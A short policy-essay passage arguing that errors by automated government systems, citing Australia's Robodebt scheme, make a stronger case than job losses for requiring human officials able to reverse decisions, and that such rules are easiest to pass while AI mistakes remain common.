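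Mistakes by automated systems may be a better reason to act than job losses. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's government used an unlawful automated calculation, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from more than 400,000 people who had received benefits. The system was much simpler than modern AI, but the obvious remedy for both is to have an official who understands the decision and has the power to reverse it. This also keeps some human control over the state, so the remedy for the near-term harm also works against gradual disempowerment. The EU's postponed duties are based on the same idea.

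But AI makes fewer mistakes as it improves, so voters may see less need for the official just as the office becomes unable to work without AI. Lawmakers therefore have the best chance of passing such rules while mistakes are still common enough to make people angry.
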